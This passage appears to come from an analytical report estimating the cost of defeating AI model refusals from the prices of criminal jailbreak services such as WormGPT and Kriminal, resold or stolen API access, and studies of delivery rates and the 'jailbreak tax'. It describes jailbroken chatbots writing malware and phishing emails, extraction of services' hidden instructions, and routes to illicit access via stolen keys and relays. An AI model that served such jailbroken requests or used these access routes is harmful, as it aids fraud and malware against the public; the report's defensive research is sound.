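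If those are all the paid orders, seven of the ten produced a service. The delivery rate, the share of paid orders that yield what the seller advertised, would then be at most 70%. With only ten orders, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%. The count is slightly uncertain, but the possible corrections are small compared with that interval. If Lin and colleagues also paid for DarkBARD and received nothing, the rate would be seven out of 11, or 64%. Their table marks three services as offering free copies, while their text mentions only two free samples. If all three were free, the rate would be six out of nine, or 67%.

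The calculation also assumes that every order had the same chance of arriving, which is doubtful. Buyers had reported WormGPT and FraudGPT as scams on discussion pages, though not on the pages where the sellers advertised. A customer who found those warnings before ordering would have placed only eight of the ten orders and lost money on one, for a delivery rate of 88%. Other customers may do worse than the researchers, who knew to ask for a free copy. But the researchers' questions may have put off sellers who would have served an ordinary criminal.

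The failed orders affect how to interpret the price table. Lin and colleagues point out that the Charybdis worm, a conventional piece of malware, cost $399, twice as much as BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive AI service they found. But BLACKHATGPT took their payment and sent nothing. Of the eight services with a monthly price, they obtained only three, at $64.98, $90 and $120.

### Testing what arrives

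A working login is not enough to verify an offer, because the service may not give the help that the seller advertised. Lin and colleagues tested this with 31 harmful requests from the sellers' own advertisements, sending each one three times. Sophos sent only one request to Luciferus in 2026, which is too few to distinguish a reliable service from one that happens to answer once.

EscapeGPT produced code that compiled in 67% of its responses to malware requests, but XXXGPT did so in only 5%. If a service had to do this in at least half of its responses to count as delivered, only EscapeGPT, DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT would pass. The delivery rate would then fall from 70% to 40%, or to 30% if DarkGPT was one of the free samples.

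Code that compiles may still be useless. Two security professionals examined 30 pieces of generated code that had compiled and escaped detection, and found that four did nothing malicious. Lin and colleagues also asked the services for programs to exploit two known flaws in one piece of software, again using requests from the advertisements. Of 50 attempts, 22 compiled and none worked, so none of the nine services delivered if delivery means a working exploit. An analyst should decide what counts as delivery before placing the first order, because the choice can change the delivery rate from 70% to zero.

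Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and performance. The evidence is limited because only three of the services they obtained had prices in the same unit. The cheapest of the three, EscapeGPT, performed best, but the most expensive, BadGPT, outperformed XXXGPT.

Test results also go out of date. All four services that scored above 50% had stopped working by March 2024. Three ran on older models that OpenAI retired on 4 January that year, and the fourth lost its hosting. The four services that still worked had scored between 5% and 29%. Yet 24 of the 25 listings were still up, and the websites of WormGPT and BLACKHATGPT were still online in June 2024. Anyone collecting prices from those pages would have recorded asking prices for services that were defunct or had perhaps never existed.

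A more recent audit shows how hard it can be for a customer to notice a failed delivery. In the second half of 2025, *Real Money, Fake Models* tested eight models from each of three popular sellers of unofficial API access. It sent each of the 24 endpoints a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. On endpoints that the researchers had set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Correcting for both errors raises the estimated share of substituted models from 46% to about 47%, so test errors can't explain the result.

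One seller had five mismatches out of eight endpoints, another had four and the third had two. Twenty-four endpoints from three sellers are much weaker evidence than 24 endpoints from separate sellers would be. The researchers chose these three sellers from 17 partly for their popularity, and four of the 17 had closed before publication.

Some substitutions were clearly bad for the customer. One seller charged the official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The same seller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and apparently supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model. Even the right model could perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three sellers but scored about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the sellers limited how much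 the model could reason to save money.

The delivery rate also depends on the test here. All 24 endpoints gave answers, 13 matched the advertised model, and only four raised no concerns when the researchers also considered accuracy, response times and a statistical comparison of the answers. The researchers found no relationship between a seller's price and the loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that more expensive sellers are more likely to deliver what they advertise, but a regression on 24 endpoints could easily miss a moderate effect.

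Okta found a cruder version of the same problem. A seller offered a "created" account with an AI video company for $40 in cryptocurrency and claimed it would last longer than a hacked account because no rightful owner would notice it. The seller supplied a username and password and promised that the account would become a paid membership when its trial ended. Okta calls this a ruse. The company already gave free trials to new users, so the $40 doesn't measure the cost of getting past its sign-up checks.

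### The market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", or bad car, but buyers don't, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. The average quality falls, buyers offer even less, and more good cars leave the market.

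The same can happen with malicious AI services. Suppose a working subscription is worth $150 to a customer and costs an honest seller $90 to provide, while a fraudster has no costs. If a share q of the sellers are honest and customers can't tell which, a customer will pay at most $150 × q. Honest sellers cover their costs only if

150q ≥ 90

so at least 60% of sellers have to be honest. At 70%, a customer will pay up to $105 and the market survives. If more fraudsters arrive and the honest share drops to 50%, a customer will pay no more than $75. Honest sellers then leave, and only the fraudsters remain. The interval of 35% to 93% from the Malla purchases is too wide to show which side of such a threshold the market was on.

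Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio applied Akerlof's argument to underground markets in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). They studied open chat channels where people traded stolen card numbers and bank logins. Many sellers, known as rippers, took the money and delivered nothing, and a ripper who got caught could come back under another name. Herley and Florêncio described the losses as a tax on every trade in the channel. Established criminals could avoid the tax by dealing only with people they knew, which left the open channels to newcomers and the rippers who preyed on them. If the same is true of AI services, an analyst can learn little from public prices about what experienced criminals pay. Herley and Florêncio also warned against using advertisements to estimate how much money an underground market makes.

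Their title refers to another argument, that nobody would sell a bank login for a few dollars if it were easy to take thousands from the account. This argument works less well for jailbreaks. Once a thief empties an account, the login is worthless to everyone else, so a low price suggests that the money is hard to get out. A jailbreak seller can sell the same text to hundreds of customers, and may charge each one very little even if it works.

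Sellers of malicious AI services have ways to win customers' trust, but these worked unevenly in 2023. Customers consistently reviewed Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT well, and three of those four passed the 50% mark. XXXGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT offered free copies, but only DarkGPT passed. WormGPT's seller had the oldest account in the study, dating from January 2021, but the researchers' order never arrived. Bans have limits too, since BreachForums had already banned the seller of Okta's $40 account. Some unofficial API sellers now use badges to claim that their models have passed verification, though customers will find the badges hard to verify. Several websites also offer to test sellers' claims.

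### What a buyer spends before being served

Fraud makes the asking price too low as an estimate of what a customer spends. Suppose every order costs p and has a chance q of arriving, and the customer keeps ordering until one does. Let E be the total that the customer can expect to spend. The first order costs p. With probability 1 − q it fails, and the customer is back at the beginning, expecting to spend another E:

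E = p + (1 − q) × E

E = p/q

At $100 an order and a delivery rate of 70%, the customer can expect to spend $143 per successful delivery. Across the 95% interval for the delivery rate, that figure ranges from $107 to $288. The uncertainty also raises the best estimate, because a low delivery rate adds more to the bill than an equally likely high one saves. An analyst who starts by treating every delivery rate from zero to 100% as equally likely, then updates on seven deliveries from ten orders, should expect the customer to spend $157.

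Circumventing safeguards takes time as well as money. If a $100 order takes two hours to arrange and check, and the customer values that time at $50 an hour, each attempt costs $200. At a 70% delivery rate, the expected total per successful delivery is $286.

The formula assumes that each order has the same, independent chance of success. But a second order from a fraudster will fail like the first, so a sensible customer tries another seller, and a small market has few to try. If k of the n sellers are honest and the customer tries them in random order, the expected number of orders needed to get a working product is (n + 1)/(k + 1). With seven honest sellers out of ten, this is 1.375, close to the 1.43 that p/q implies. With one honest seller out of three, it is two, where p/q implies three. If no seller has a working product, the customer can't buy one at any price. This may usually be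 the case for the first few days after a company releases a new model.

Some customers also give up. At the same price and a 70% delivery rate, a customer who would give up after two failed orders spends an average of $130 and has a 9% chance of getting nothing. The average is below $143 only because it includes people who never got the service. For a risk estimate, the 9% who give up may matter more than the $13 difference in average spending.

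Prices and delivery rates may also be related. The three services that failed to arrive in the Malla study had asking prices of €90, €109 and $199 a month, somewhat higher on the whole than the monthly services that did arrive. An analyst who divides an average price by an average delivery rate ignores this. If there are enough orders, it is better to calculate p/q separately for groups of similar sellers.

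The formula also fails when customers don't realise they have been cheated. Somebody who pays for GPT-5 and gets GLM-4-9B may never reorder, and would then have spent p rather than p/q, but for less capable help than the price suggests. A subscription that stops working halfway through is a partial failure of the same kind.

### Payment records

Advertisements show asking prices, but some cryptocurrency payments are public and show that somebody paid. Lin and colleagues found one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used. Between 20 July and 12 September 2023, the Bitcoin address received 27 payments totaling 0.2414 bitcoin, and the Ethereum address received 57 payments totaling 2.4116 ether. Lin and colleagues valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542. They reported revenue of $28,325, or about $15,965 a month.

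Those values are wrong. Dividing $26,783 by 0.2414 gives about $110,900 per bitcoin. On 27 September 2023, 15 days after the last payment, CoinMarketCap listed bitcoin at $26,353. Bitcoin would have had to lose three quarters of its value in about two weeks for both prices to be right. The ether value is too low, implying about $639 a coin when the market price was $1,597.

| | Amount received | Value in the paper | At 27 September 2023 rates | At 21 October 2023 rates |
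|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 0.2414 | $26,783 | $6,362 | $7,223 |
| Ether | 2.4116 | $1,542 | $3,852 | $3,929 |
| Total | | $28,325 | $10,214 | $11,152 |

Neither date falls within the period of the payments, so the corrected totals are approximate, but the revenue was clearly nearer $10,000 than $28,000. Lin and colleagues probably added up the prices of one bitcoin and one ether instead of the value of the coins received. Their $26,783 is close to the price of a bitcoin that autumn, and the news site Forkast reported ether at $1,543 in an article apparently from mid-October, about when their data collection ended. Nobody seems to have confirmed this explanation. The published paper contains the error, and the conference slides repeat the total as $28,000.

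Lin and colleagues say they checked that the payments were consistent with the selling prices. The corrected total of $10,214 fits those prices better than their total of $28,325. It averages about $122 across the 84 payments, close to the asking price of €109, while theirs averages $337. The match is partly a coincidence, though, because the bitcoin payments averaged $236 and the ether payments $68. Some customers probably paid for several months, and others must have paid less than the advertised price.

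A mistake like this affects anything an analyst calculates from it. Dividing revenue by the monthly price of €109 (roughly $118) gives 240 customer-months from the published total and 87 from the corrected one. If finding a bypass had cost WormGPT's seller $2,000, recovering that cost would have taken about $8 per customer-month using the published total, or $23 using the corrected one. In a larger market, the analyst could compare WormGPT with a dozen other sellers and notice that it looked odd, but Lin and colleagues had payment records for only one of the 14 services.

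Even a correct total shows only what people paid. The researchers paid for WormGPT and got nothing, so an unknown part of that revenue may have come from other cheated customers, and it may include the researchers' own payment. The total could also be too low if the seller used other addresses.

### Reporting the uncertainty

A useful record pairs each price with what the investigator knows about the offer. The entry for EscapeGPT might be "$64.98 a month, August 2023, sample obtained, based on GPT-3.5, code compiled in 67% of responses, gone by March 2024." The entry for BLACKHATGPT would be "$199 a month, August 2023, paid, nothing arrived." The average of the two, about $132, is neither the price of a service anyone received nor the cost of defeating a safeguard. An analyst should give separate ranges for verified prices and asking prices, with the number of sellers behind each.

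A price survey should also record offers that list no price. In June 2026 ZeroFox found a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all the major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and gave no prices. Two days later a member of another forum claimed to have got past the restrictions of Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day of its release, and posted the file for others to use. ZeroFox reports no test of either claim and notes that it can't always verify its information independently. The Fable 5 file is evidence about the safeguards only if it worked, and in that case a survey of priced offers alone would have missed the cheapest offer, which was free.

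Prices can vary so widely that an average is meaningless. Rapid7 describes free tools such as KawaiiGPT, memberships that start at a few dozen dollars, and professional systems that cost thousands, though it warns that these prices are only indicative. It attributes the higher prices to reliable operators and connections with other criminal tools, so those prices cover much more than getting past a refusal.

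Much of the recent evidence comes from security companies, which have a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Okta's post recommends Okta's own products for stopping fraudulent sign-ups, and ZeroFox's report ends with an invitation to see its service. A failed jailbreak or a forum with nothing new makes poor publicity, so these companies may report alarming offers more often than dull ones. Their doubts about what sellers offer deserve more weight, because doubts do less to sell protection. Okta exposed the $40 account as a fraud, Rapid7 describes some services as public models repackaged at inflated prices, and Cisco Talos thinks fraud among sellers is one reason many criminals prefer to abuse legitimate models.

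Academics also benefit from striking results, even if they have nothing to sell. Lin and colleagues described WormGPT's revenue as "staggering" in their introduction, but the corrected figure is roughly $6,000 a month.

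## Working back from a jailbreak service's price to the cost of defeating refusals

The price of a wrapper service covers the use of somebody else's model, hosting and payment fees, the fixed cost of the bypass, compensation for legal risk, and profit. An analyst who wants to know how hard the refusals were to defeat mostly needs the fixed cost, and has to estimate the other parts or use a method that doesn't require them.

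### What the price has to cover

Model usage is the easiest cost to estimate because providers publish their prices. xAI's *Key Information*, a price list last updated on 10 October 2026, gives prices of $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Grok 4.3, and $2 and $6 for Grok 4.7. If each message sends the model 3,000 tokens, including the jailbreak and the earlier conversation, and the reply is 1,000 tokens long, the seller pays xAI about 0.6 cents a message for Grok 4.3, or 1.2 cents for Grok 4.7. A seller whose accounts keep getting banned also has to pay for new ones.

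Hosting and payment fees are probably small for a website that runs no model of its own. Legal risk is harder to estimate. The people behind the original WormGPT closed it on 8 August 2023, the day the journalist Brian Krebs published its creator's name, according to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a study for the security company Cato Networks. A seller who worries about being identified will want to charge more than the tokens cost, but sellers don't advertise the size of that markup.

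Profit can be large even in a competitive market, as it was for the CAPTCHA-solving operator who kept half his revenue. Some of the profit comes from things other than the bypass. Rapid7 finds that many criminal buyers care most about convenience and perceived safety, so they may be paying for an easy checkout and a seller who asks no questions.

### The seller's break-even bound

An analyst can limit the fixed cost without knowing how the seller divides up the rest. Let F be the fixed cost of finding the bypass, p the price of a message, v the variable cost of serving it, and N the number of messages the seller sells before the bypass stops working. (N counted customers in the earlier formula for the break-even price.) The seller takes in N × p and spends N × v on serving customers. What remains after paying for the bypass is

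N × (p − v) − F

A seller who expected at least to break even must have expected this to be zero or more, so

F ≤ N × (p − v)

If a seller expects to sell 10,000 messages at 10 cents each, and each costs 2 cents to serve, the bypass can have cost at most $800. At $50 an hour, that is 16 hours of searching.

Hosting, legal risk and profit would have to come out of the same $800. Leaving them out loosens the bound but doesn't make it wrong. An analyst who doesn't know v can set it to zero and use the whole revenue as the bound.

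The bound fails if the seller makes a loss. If someone spends $5,000 on a jailbreak but sells only 10,000 messages, for $800 in total, before the provider patches it, an analyst who sees only the sales will wrongly conclude that the jailbreak cost at most $800.

It also fails if the analyst counts only past sales. A new service may have sold 10,000 messages and expect to sell another 90,000, in which case spending $8,000 on the bypass would have made sense. Free messages raise the same problem, because a seller may give them away to attract customers who will pay later.

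If the seller copied the jailbreak from a forum, the inequality still holds, but F is only the cost of copying it. The person who found it may have spent a hundred times as much, or may have found it for fun.

Sellers can have other income too. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes a study of 163 threads on 21 forums from January to July 2025, where customers worried that services logged their questions or secretly collected their data. A seller who can make money from customers' data may charge less for messages than they cost to provide.

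N is usually the hardest number to find, but leaks may sometimes supply it. Help Net Security reports that a breach of WormGPT in 2026 exposed the emails, payment data and subscription tiers of roughly 19,000 users. Records like these could show how many people paid and for how long, though an analyst would need legal advice before handling them.

### Kriminal's claims and its code

Kriminal, a chatbot Todd described as a reseller of jailbroken Grok, is a good case to apply the bound to because its prices, suppliers and message count are all public. Its operators told members of a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API."

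ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* contradicts them. ThreatDown, the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. The code lists xAI as the main engine for all chat and agent runs, next to a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. It lists other companies for web search and some specialist models. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it said it was Grok 4 and gave them the instructions that Kriminal adds to every request. ThreatDown treats those answers as suggestive, since operators can make a chatbot give any answer they like.

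The code names Grok 3, but the chatbot gives a different version. Both may be right. According to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, the company has answered requests for Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 since that date and bills them at Grok 4.3's price. The code also names the variants Grok 3 Fast and Grok 3 Mini, which are not on xAI's retirement list, so Grok 4.3 is only a reasonable guess.

The evidence that Kriminal uses Anthropic's Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude for long documents at 15 cents a message but doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to it, and Todd points out that nothing the chatbot said confirmed this use.

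Kriminal has a free tier and four paid ones. The table assumes that the customer uses the full monthly allowance, that every message goes to Grok 4.3, and that messages are the length assumed above.

| Tier | Monthly price | Messages | Price per message | Model usage | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENT | $12.99 | about 200 | 6.5 cents | $1.25 | $11.74 |
| OPERATIVE | $34.99 | about 600 | 5.8 cents | $3.75 | $31.24 |
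| SHADOW DEV | $59.99 | about 1,200 | 5.0 cents | $7.50 | $52.49 |
| GHOST | $99.00 | about 1,800 | 5.5 cents | $11.25 | $87.75 |

Usage accounts for only about a tenth of each price, and features also affect it. The GHOST tier includes four specialised "agents", which is probably why a message costs more there than in SHADOW DEV. The code mode, which Kriminal advertises for writing exploits, is available only from the OPERATIVE tier up. A subscriber who wants it pays at least $34.99 a month, almost three times the $12.99 that ThreatDown and others quote as the price of access.

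### What Kriminal's sales could have paid for

Kriminal's customers can also pay 10 cents a message without subscribing. Its operators claimed more than 18,400 messages and more than 2,300 active users on the homepage, or about eight messages per user. If customers paid 10 cents for every message, the operators took in about $1,840.

Usage at Grok 4.3 prices would have cost the sellers about $115, leaving $1,725. With much longer messages, say 20,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, it would have cost $644 and left $1,196. On these assumptions, revenue from the messages sold so far could have paid for a bypass costing at most $1,725, or about 35 hours of work at $50 an hour.

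That figure leaves nothing for the operators' other costs or profit. If they wanted $500 a month to compensate for the risk of prosecution and had been in business for three months, only $225 would remain for the bypass, the website and their profit.

The assumption that customers paid for every message matters more than the price of tokens. In the WormGPT service that Positive Technologies and ITMO examined, about one account in 20 had a paid subscription. If customers paid for one in 20 of Kriminal's messages, the operators took in $92 and spent $115 on usage, so they lost money even before other expenses.

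Subscriptions could instead push revenue above $1,840. If one in 20 of Kriminal's users, or 115 people, took the cheapest subscription, they would pay $1,494 a month, or $2,988 over two months, whether or not they sent any messages. Their allowance for the two months would be 46,000 messages, so even sending all 18,400 messages claimed on the site would use only 40% of it.

The $1,840 is therefore an upper limit only for a business that sells messages at 10 cents. It is weak evidence of what the operators spent, because they may have copied the jailbreak or may be counting on future sales, and they reported the message count themselves. It also doesn't measure what someone else would have to spend to find a new jailbreak for Grok after xAI blocks this one.

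One of xAI's charges could tell an analyst something about its filters. When xAI catches a violation before the model starts to answer, it charges a fee of $0.05 for requests made through one of its interfaces, the Responses API. Suppose the filter catches a share r of requests and the seller pays to retry until one gets through. Each answer then costs an extra

$0.05 × r/(1 − r)

If the filter catches half of the requests, the extra cost is 5 cents an answer. A seller charging 10 cents and spending 0.6 cents on usage loses money once the filter catches more than about 65% of requests. If a subscriber pays 5 cents a message, the seller loses money above about 47%. So if Kriminal used this interface, paid for its own retries and covered its costs, the filter would have to be missing a sizable share of its requests. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether any of those conditions hold,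 but xAI could check them from its billing records.

### What a verified offer caps

The price is more useful for estimating what a customer spends. Once an investigator has verified an offer, its price plus the value of the time and risk involved in buying it is the most that anyone who can deal with the same seller would need to spend to get the same help from the same model. If Kriminal's OPERATIVE tier delivered and took two hours to arrange and check, a customer who valued their time at $50 an hour would spend about $135 in money and time.

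This upper bound doesn't depend on the seller's profits or on who found the jailbreak, but it requires a price and a successful test for the same offer. Recent evidence rarely includes both. ThreatDown gives Kriminal's prices but doesn't report testing it with a prohibited request. Simonovich tested two newer services called WormGPT, one apparently built on Grok and the other on the open model Mixtral. Both wrote a phishing email and a script for collecting login details from Windows 11, but he gives no prices. Help Net Security reports both a price and Sophos's single test for Luciferus, but if the service runs on Qwen, the price is an upper bound only on the cost of getting malware code from an open model.

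Even if a service answers the test questions, it may not have bypassed any safeguards, because the underlying model might answer them too. The investigator should first put the same questions directly to that model. For Kriminal, that probably means asking Grok 4.3 with its reasoning turned off, which is how xAI now answers requests for Grok 3. The investigator should get xAI's permission, test the service and the model on the same day, and repeat each question several times.

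Suppose Grok gives useful answers to 60 of 100 questions when asked directly, and Kriminal gives useful answers to the same 60 and to 30 of the 40 that Grok refuses. A customer who sends all 100 to Kriminal pays $10 and gets 30 extra answers, at 33 cents each. A customer who asks Grok first and sends Kriminal only the 40 refused questions pays $4, or 13 cents for each extra answer, but also risks losing their Grok account. If Grok answered all 90 when asked directly, we could learn from Kriminal's price how much customers value convenience or anonymity, but nothing about refusals.

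This possibility is realistic. Cisco Talos studied files and other traces left by attackers and found that most of them got models to comply without sophisticated techniques. In the Malla study, Lin and colleagues found that BadGPT and XXXGPT both used GPT-3.5. They list XXXGPT as relying on jailbreak prompts and BadGPT as running on a "censored" model, which suggests that BadGPT's customers paid $120 a month for an ordinary chatbot. Yet BadGPT's code compiled more often than XXXGPT's.

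### Why a low price need not mean weak refusals

ThreatDown argues that safety depends on advanced AI being too expensive for criminals, and then points out that access starts at $12.99. That is the price of 200 messages from someone who already has a jailbreak for Grok. It could be low for several reasons even if the jailbreak was very hard to find, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of defeating Grok's refusals.

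A jailbreak rarely stays secret for long. Researchers got Kriminal's instructions by asking for them, and Simonovich extracted the instructions from both of the services he tested. A few days after he first got them from the Grok-based WormGPT, he found that the seller had changed them and added rules against revealing them. Forum users also share jailbreaks. If finding one costs $20,000 and three other sellers copy it within a week, those three don't have to recover the $20,000. Competition will then push the price towards the cost of usage, hosting and risk, and the seller who paid for the search must match that price or leave the market.

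Free uncensored models also limit what sellers can charge. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reports that in July 2026 ThreatDown counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. (Lin, Li and colleagues' larger count used a classifier as well as labels, so the difference doesn't show a decline.) Some hosted services are also free. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* (2025) describes a dark-web chatbot that needs no account. The security firm Resecurity found that it would write malicious scripts, though some requests took three to five minutes.

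Suppose a customer could run an open model for $15 a month and thinks Grok's better answers are worth another $10. That customer will pay at most $25 a month for jailbroken Grok, however hard the jailbreak is to find. If xAI strengthens its refusals until the service costs $60 a month to run, the seller can't raise the price to $60 and will probably close or switch to another model. An analyst who looks only at the prices still on offer will miss the $60 cost.

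Model usage has also become cheaper. xAI opened its API in October 2024 at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Metronome, a billing software company. At those prices, the message in the example would have cost 3 cents. Grok 3 later cost $3 and $15, according to Sim's *Grok 3 Latest*, which would have brought the message down to 2.4 cents. With Grok 4.3, it now costs about 0.6 cents. Over that period, a seller could have cut the price of 200 messages by $4.75 and made the same profit, even if the refusals had not changed.

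### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The cheapest subscriptions cost far less than they did in 2023, but one widely repeated price has the wrong date. The Record gave €60 to €100 a month as the price of newer services in 2025, but that range seems to come from Simonovich's account of the original WormGPT. Red Hot Cyber's *"Jailbreak as a Service" is Coming* (2025) put the same €60 in its headline as a current price. The yearly price of €550 and the €5,000 private set-up also come from Simonovich's passage on WormGPT, so they are 2023 prices too. Simonovich gives no prices for the services he tested in 2025.

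Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) is the best source for the lowest subscription price. It describes MessiahGPT, a service that offers 50 free questions without registration and paid plans from $8 a month. Its operators claim to have trained their own model from scratch without any safety training, which Trellix, a security company, could not verify. If the claim is true, or if MessiahGPT is a relabelled open model, the operators had no commercial safeguards to defeat, so the $8 price can't be used to estimate the cost of defeating them.

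| Offer | Date | Monthly price | Price per message | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malla services | 2023 | about $65 to $199 | 1.6 to 10 cents, for two services that charged by the message | Older OpenAI models or open models, where known |
| DIG AI | 2025 | Free | Free | Unknown |
| MessiahGPT | 2026 | From $8, after 50 free questions | Not stated | Claimed to be its own |
| Kriminal | 2026 | $12.99 to $99 | 5.0 to 6.5 cents by subscription; 10 or 15 cents otherwise | Mainly Grok |
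| Luciferus | 2026 | $22 to $75 | Not stated | Probably Qwen |
| APEX AI | 2026 | $100, described as an introductory price | Not stated | Unknown |

Broader surveys give higher figures. Ведомости reports that the security company Group-IB knew in January 2026 of at least three sellers charging $30 to $200 a month, with more than 1,000 users. Skulkin, of BI.ZONE, puts standard subscriptions at $20 to $50 and premium ones at $200 to $350, with the most expensive reaching $1,000 a month or $3,000 a year. At that top price, a year costs the same as three months, which may mean that sellers expect few customers to stay beyond three months.

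Some sellers now offer free tiers. Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon told a conference in June that these had made the financial barrier to entry "virtually zero", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web*. She was describing AI crime tools in general. A free tier may also allow only a few questions or run on a weak model.

The price per message has changed much less than the price of a subscription. In 2023, FreedomGPT charged 10 cents a message and DarkGPT less than 2 cents. Kriminal now charges 10 cents, or between 5 and 6.5 cents for subscribers who use their whole allowance. Subscriptions have become cheaper partly because sellers now offer smaller ones.

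How much a customer saves therefore depends on how many messages they send. EscapeGPT cost $64.98 a month in 2023, and Lin and colleagues recorded no limit on messages. A customer who sends 150 messages a month can now subscribe to Kriminal for $12.99, which is 80% less. One who sends 1,000 needs the $59.99 tier and saves only 8%. Today's customer also gets a much more capable model, so the same price would buy more help. These changes could have happened without refusals becoming weaker, and refusals could even have become stronger while usage costs fell.

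### When the answers get worse

A jailbreak can get past a refusal and still leave the customer with a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy is lost. It is hard to mark instructions for something harmful, so they made models refuse harmless questions that had known answers, such as school maths problems. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

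t = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

They counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so further refusals would not affect the result.

The worst jailbreak cut accuracy on maths problems by 92%, while others barely reduced it. How often a jailbreak got past refusals did not reliably predict how good its answers were. The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals by rewording maths problems to mention harmful subjects. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

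Larger models did no better in that study, which covered versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found the opposite after testing 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of mostly biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The strongest jailbreak against Anthropic's filters got past them at least 92% of the time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

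The studies used different models and jailbreaks, and Zhu and colleagues counted every question, including any that the model failed to answer. They tried ten ways of asking and reported the best result, as a skilled attacker might. A novice using a ready-made chatbot could lose more of the model's capability. The researchers work for Anthropic, but their result doesn't make the company's safeguards look better, and they advise against relying on the jailbreak tax in a safety case.

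An analyst can adjust a price for the tax by dividing it by 1 − t. For a message that costs 10 cents:

| Accuracy lost | Where it was measured | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | Opus 4.6, average of 28 jailbreaks | 10.8 cents |
| 26% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, worst jailbreak | 13.5 cents |
| 33.1% | Haiku 4.5, average of 28 jailbreaks | 14.9 cents |
| 92% | Llama 3.1, worst jailbreak on maths | $1.25 |

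The adjusted price is what a customer pays to get as many correct answers as 10 cents would buy from the same model without the loss. It assumes that the customer can recognise a wrong answer and might get a right one by asking again. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer, and would then spend only 10 cents but act on bad advice.

The loss can also grow over a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps, the original model gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake makes the task fail. The model then completes the task 60% of the time. If a jailbreak takes 7.7% off the accuracy of each step, that falls to 27%, so each completed task costs more than twice as much. In preliminary tests on a task where the model acts over several steps, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. They also found larger losses on questions that needed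 more reasoning, though five sets of questions are too few to be sure of the pattern.

None of these figures comes from Grok or from a service that criminals can buy. An investigator could measure Kriminal's own tax by sending a few hundred maths problems once through Kriminal and once directly to the same version of Grok, then comparing the accuracy of the answers. Harmless problems would work because Kriminal adds its instructions to every request. At 10 cents each, 300 problems would cost $30.

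## What the price of stolen and resold access measures

Kriminal appears to buy its access to Grok from xAI. Other sellers get access by theft or fraud and resell it without adding a jailbreak. Their customers get the same model with the same refusals as everyone else, so the price can at best measure how hard it is to get and keep an account.

### From stolen keys to relays

Some of the supply comes from infected computers. Okta examined data that malware had taken from 5,871 machines in 162 countries and that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data included thousands of working login credentials for technology and AI companies and dozens of working API keys, very roughly one key per hundred machines. Sellers also advertise software that checks whether a stolen login still works.

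Other thieves look for AI servers that their owners have left open to the internet. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study for Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners found the open servers, and two to eight hours later, on average, machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc tested what the servers could do. The marketplace then used Discord and Telegram to advertise access to more than 30 model providers. Many of the servers under attack run open models, so some of the access silver.inc sells may not be subject to a commercial provider's safeguards.

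Fraudulent sign-ups exploit the free credit that companies give to new customers. Okta reports that in July 2026 Amazon offered new cloud customers $100 of credit, which they could spend on Claude, and another $100 for completing certain activities. Okta also logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service from 251 internet addresses. In one article Okta says the attempts happened within a month, but in another it dates the logs from June 2023 to July 2026. The first period implies about 3,500 attempts a day and the second fewer than 100, so the figure isn't a sound basis for estimating what a fake account costs until Okta clears up the dates.

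Some resellers pay for the access they sell. In China, where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, resellers buy a $200 Claude Max subscription and split it among several customers, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). They also buy other people's unused allowances and use discounts for companies and universities.

Merchants sell all these accounts to relay operators, whose software replaces any that the provider bans. Willison (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, notes that the software is mostly open source and has legitimate uses. Some customers are resellers who buy in bulk and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. Qian found that few people run more than one or two links of this chain. If a provider shuts down a relay, someone else can connect the same account merchants and customers.

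### Relay prices in 2026

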